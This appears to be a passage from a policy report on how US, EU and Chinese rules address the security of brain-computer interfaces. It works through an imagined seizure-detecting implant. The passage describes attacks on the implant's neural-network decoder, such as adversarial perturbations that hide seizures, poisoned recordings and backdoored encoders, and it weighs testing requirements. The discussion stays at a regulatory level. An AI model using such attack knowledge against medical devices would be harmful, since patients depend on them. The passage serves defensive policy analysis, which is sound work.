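The FDA's most relevant text is its January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled device software, which is still a draft. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the FDA tells manufacturers of cyber devices in the draft to address these AI risks: data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift.

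| US text | Status | Poisoning, evasion and model inversion | Adversarial test of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Law, in force | Not named | Not required |
| Premarket cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Recommendations, in force | Not named | Not specifically recommended |
| Implanted BCI guidance, 2021 | Recommendations, in force | Not named | Not specifically recommended |
| AI-enabled device guidance, 2025 | Draft | All three named | No set test, attack strength or pass mark |

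The draft was on the lower-priority "B-list" in the FDA's plans for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. The final version will also be a set of recommendations, though it would give reviewers a firmer basis for asking how a company tested its decoder.

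For more detail, the FDA points manufacturers to industry standards, including ANSI/AAMI SW96 on managing security risk in medical devices and IEC 81001-5-1 on secure development of health software. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a newer document, AAMI CR515:2025, which gives detailed advice on threat models for medical devices that use machine learning.

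### An imagined epilepsy implant

Suppose a company has built an implant for epilepsy. A small neural network reads signals from electrodes near where the seizures start and triggers stimulation when it detects one. The company adapted the network from a public encoder, using recordings from three hospitals. Doctors change the settings through a magnetic link, and the patient's phone sends recordings to the company's server.

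**The trial.** The company first needs the FDA's permission to test the implant in people, called an investigational device exemption. At this stage the FDA recommends a reduced set of security documents:

- a consent form that includes the cybersecurity risks;
- diagrams of the whole system, of how an attack might harm many patients at once, and of how updates reach the implant;
- descriptions of functions with safety risks, such as programming the implant;
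- the software bill of materials;
- general labelling about connections and updates.

The FDA says a threat model, a security risk assessment and test results "could be helpful", but it does not specifically recommend them. Volunteers could therefore receive the implant before anyone outside the company has asked how its decoder behaves under attack. The agency says it wants to balance innovation against security while designs are still changing. It reserves the right to raise new security questions when the company applies to sell the device.

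To sell a Class III implant, the company then applies for premarket approval. The FDA now recommends a full threat model, and suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop and replay messages. It also recommends covering risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal. A threat model built this way would include some of the attacks described in earlier sections, but the company would decide whether to include the others.

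| Attack | Would the submission examine it? |
|---|---|
| Reprogramming the stimulator wirelessly | Yes, through authentication, authorisation and penetration tests |
| Replaying or altering brain data in transit | Yes, as a threat to the link |
| False signals entering through the electrodes | Partly, through separate tests of electromagnetic interference |
| A small perturbation that hides a seizure from the decoder | Only if the company puts the decoder in the threat model |
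| Poisoned recordings or a backdoor in the public encoder | Only as a general supply-chain risk |
| Private information in the trained model | Stored and transmitted data, yes; what the model itself reveals, probably not |

An authenticated link would deal with the second row but, as with headsets, not the third. Interference tests normally use standard disturbances at set strengths, but an attacker can choose a waveform that suits the decoder.

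The supply-chain row is weak because the software bill of materials lists software, not data, so it would omit the hospital recordings. It might list the encoder as a third-party component, with its version and end-of-support date, but neither would reveal a backdoor.

The FDA recommends checking that each security control works, scanning for known vulnerabilities, feeding the software malformed or unexpected inputs (fuzz testing), and hiring skilled people to try to break in (penetration testing). Reports should state who did the testing, how independent they were of the developers, and how long the testing lasted.

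Most of the tests on this list could miss an adversarial perturbation. Fuzz testing looks for inputs that the software handles badly, for example by crashing, but a perturbed brain recording is a valid input that the decoder decodes incorrectly. Random inputs are also unlikely to include an adversarial perturbation, as the random-noise controls in the first EEG attacks suggest. A penetration tester with machine-learning experience could attack the decoder, provided the company had included it in the scope of the test.

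The company's clinical results would not expose the problem either, because they come from ordinary use.

The FDA's approach provides an argument for going further. The agency expects the amount of security work to rise with the risk. In its example, a simple unconnected thermometer needs few controls, while one inside a safety-critical control loop needs substantially more. A detector that decides when to stimulate a brain is in such a loop. The recommended analysis of harm to many patients also supports going further, since one poisoned encoder would reach every patient whose implant used it.

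Section 524B requires updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) defines a risk as controlled if the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low.

Suppose that two years after a seizure-detecting implant is approved, researchers publish a way to suppress its detection. If the risk is uncontrolled, the company has to act quickly. But its remedy is to retrain the decoder, which may also change how many seizures the implant detects when it isn't under attack. Ordinary security patches rarely have this side effect. The FDA describes a patch as something that modifies device code, and it is unclear whether that includes new network parameters.

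The company could prepare for this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes future changes to the AI software and how the company will test them, and the FDA can approve it along with the device. The company would then not need a separate approval for each change that followed the plan. This helps only if the company foresaw the need to retrain against attacks.

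After approval, the company watches for new vulnerabilities, and the FDA suggests checking national databases and researchers' reports. Those databases mostly record flaws in named software products, so a weakness in a decoder might never appear there. The device's own log could also miss an attack through the electrodes, which need not cause any of the events the FDA gives as examples to record: changed settings, login attempts and odd network traffic.

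The AI draft would add monitoring of the model's performance. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre said that AI models may drift, or become less accurate, after release. Tracking missed seizures might reveal the effects of an attack without showing that an attack had caused them.

### Ethics boards without security expertise

A trial of the implant also needs approval from an institutional review board, an independent panel that US law requires for research on people. The board must judge whether the possible benefits justify the risks. It can reject a study or demand changes, and it reviews the study at least once a year.

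Wilkins and colleagues report that most review boards have no cybersecurity expert and so may not realise that an implant adds a risk of hacking to the usual risk of leaked data. A board can hire a consultant, but finding one can delay the study. Trials of implanted BCIs are rare, so a board often has to relearn the subject for each one. Volunteers also can't take the implant off when their study visits end.

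Their account of the threats shows how hard the job is. They cite evidence that software may be able to extract PINs from EEG, and simulations of attacks that flood or silence neurons. The PIN studies described earlier found modest gains over guessing, and the simulations involved no decoder. A board that worked from this list might focus on PIN theft and never ask whether anyone had tested the seizure detector, and the FDA's trial-stage documents would not lead it to ask either.

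Wilkins and colleagues recommend special training for board members and long-term follow-up of participants, noting that the FDA already requires 15 years of follow-up after gene transfer. A cheaper first step would be for boards to ask the company for the threat model that the FDA treats as optional at this stage.

### The European Union and China

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts implants that stimulate the brain in Class III. Schroder and colleagues note that devices that only monitor physiological processes can fall into Class II. For the higher classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. The regulation requires developers to follow the state of the art in information security and to protect devices against unauthorised access. It dates from 2017 and does not name any attacks on machine-learning models.

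Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists most of these attacks. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components such as the imagined company's public encoder, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a test, and it is open to argument which measures are appropriate for a decoder whose electrodes are inside the skull.

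An amendment in July 2026 postponed these EU AI Act duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in certain sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The second group includes medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, so the August 2028 date applies to the implant. The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards that would spell out the requirements were not ready. In December 2025 it also proposed applying the Act's requirements to medical devices through device law instead of directly. Adopting that proposal could change both the date and the details of the requirements.

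The group with the earlier compliance date includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which probably covers a headset application that reads mood from EEG. Oddly, such an application would have to comply with Article 15 eight months before a brain implant would.

In 2024, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for BCI research, which advise researchers and ethics committees. The country's medical-device regulator has issued a standard for devices that use BCI technology, in force since January 2026, but it only defines terms.

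### Headsets outside medical-device law

Much of the strongest evidence of attacks on working equipment concerns headsets from companies such as Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI, and US device law may never apply to them. Companies that sell headsets for meditation or games don't claim that they diagnose or treat disease, and the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for low-risk products that promote general wellness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can struggle to tell whether their software counts as a device.

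The manufacturer of such a headset does not have to give the FDA a threat model, list of components or update plan. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive or unfair practices, including broken promises about security, but normally only after the product is on sale. This gap also matters for patients, because researchers build experimental BCIs on the same inexpensive hardware and public recordings.

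The EU leaves a smaller gap. Its Medical Device Regulation covers equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even for non-medical purposes. Non-medical headsets that only record fall under general product-safety law, as Schroder and colleagues point out. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require most connected products to have basic protections and security updates. These rules should help with the unencrypted links and missing authentication that researchers keep finding in headsets, but they contain nothing specific to decoders.

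### Laws on neural data

Privacy law covers some products that device law does not. Since 2024, at least four US states have added neural data to their privacy statutes, but they define it differently and protect it to different degrees.

| State | In effect from | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Requires consent to process neural data as sensitive data, if a company uses or intends to use them for identification |
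| California | January 2025 | Lets people limit certain uses of their neural data, and excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Extends its genetic-privacy law, with its consent rules, to neurotechnology data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Requires consent to process neural data as sensitive data, but only from the central nervous system |

The experiments on re-identification make Colorado's condition look weak. A company could collect EEG only to measure attention and still hold recordings from which a network could identify the person. It is also unclear whether a model's embeddings count as neural data. A court might well include them because they come from measured brain activity, but the statutes don't discuss models trained on recordings.

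These neural-data laws generally exempt medical records already covered by federal health-privacy law. They govern what a company may do with the data and are poorly suited to dealing with someone who steals or manipulates it. For example, an attack that makes a speller type the wrong letters may not violate any of them.

UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, treat neural data as sensitive, and take particular care with children and workplace monitoring. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments may draw on it when they write laws.

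### The Yale recommendations

In 2025, Schroder and colleagues, a Yale-led team, published the most specific proposals for BCIs. Besides the updates, authentication and encryption described earlier, they want patients to be able to control when an implant connects to a network, remove previously trusted devices, and give some people read-only access. They also want regulators to require separate permissions for reading data and changing settings.

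To protect decoders from attacks, they recommend that manufacturers use adversarial training, let users choose which inputs the BCI accepts, and add a monitor that, when it detects an adversarial input, stops the system from making decisions and refers the next one to the patient. They say regulators should "require proof of training against adversarial AI attacks".

Proof of adversarial training would be a poor requirement because it would show only that a company had carried out a procedure, and patients need to know how the decoder performs under attack. The six-movement decoder in Jia and colleagues' tests would satisfy the proposed rule, although adversarial training alone left it barely better than guessing against a fully informed attacker. A regulator could instead ask for accuracy under stated attacks, along with the accuracy lost on ordinary signals. The monitor has the same drawback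 as a confirmation step, since a seizure leaves no time to ask for confirmation.

Their evidence for some of these proposals is weak. They call adversarial attacks the primary risk to BCIs for now, but omit them from their summary of threats, which lists only stolen data, tampered updates, altered settings, unauthorised access and exposed connections. Their main example is the flickering video game, which did not involve an implant. The recommendations on updates and access are better supported, since researchers have already reprogrammed a commercial neurostimulator without permission.

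### Are laboratory attacks too remote to regulate?

There is no documented attack on a patient, and most decoder studies gave the attacker extensive access. Wilkins and colleagues call cyberattacks on wireless BCIs theoretical and the risk very difficult to quantify. Security work also has drawbacks. Encryption uses an implant's very limited power, adversarial training can lower everyday accuracy, and extra documentation delays devices that might let paralysed people speak.

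The FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents or models, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It also says that if a penetration tester can exploit a flaw today, exploiting it will probably become easier over the life of the device, which Schroder and colleagues put at 12 to 15 years for a brain-computer interface. They also cite a chip design that encrypts data within an implant's power limits, which weakens the argument that encryption uses too much power.

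The objection is stronger against some rules than others. An authenticated programming link protects against an attack that researchers have carried out on real equipment, so requiring one needs little further evidence. A compulsory pass mark for decoders would be premature, because no one knows what size of perturbation an attacker could deliver to an implanted electrode, and a badly chosen limit could push companies towards less accurate detectors. Requiring companies to test the decoder and disclose the result avoids both problems. The test uses stored recordings, so it puts no patient at risk, and for the imagined implant it would cost very little compared with a surgical trial.
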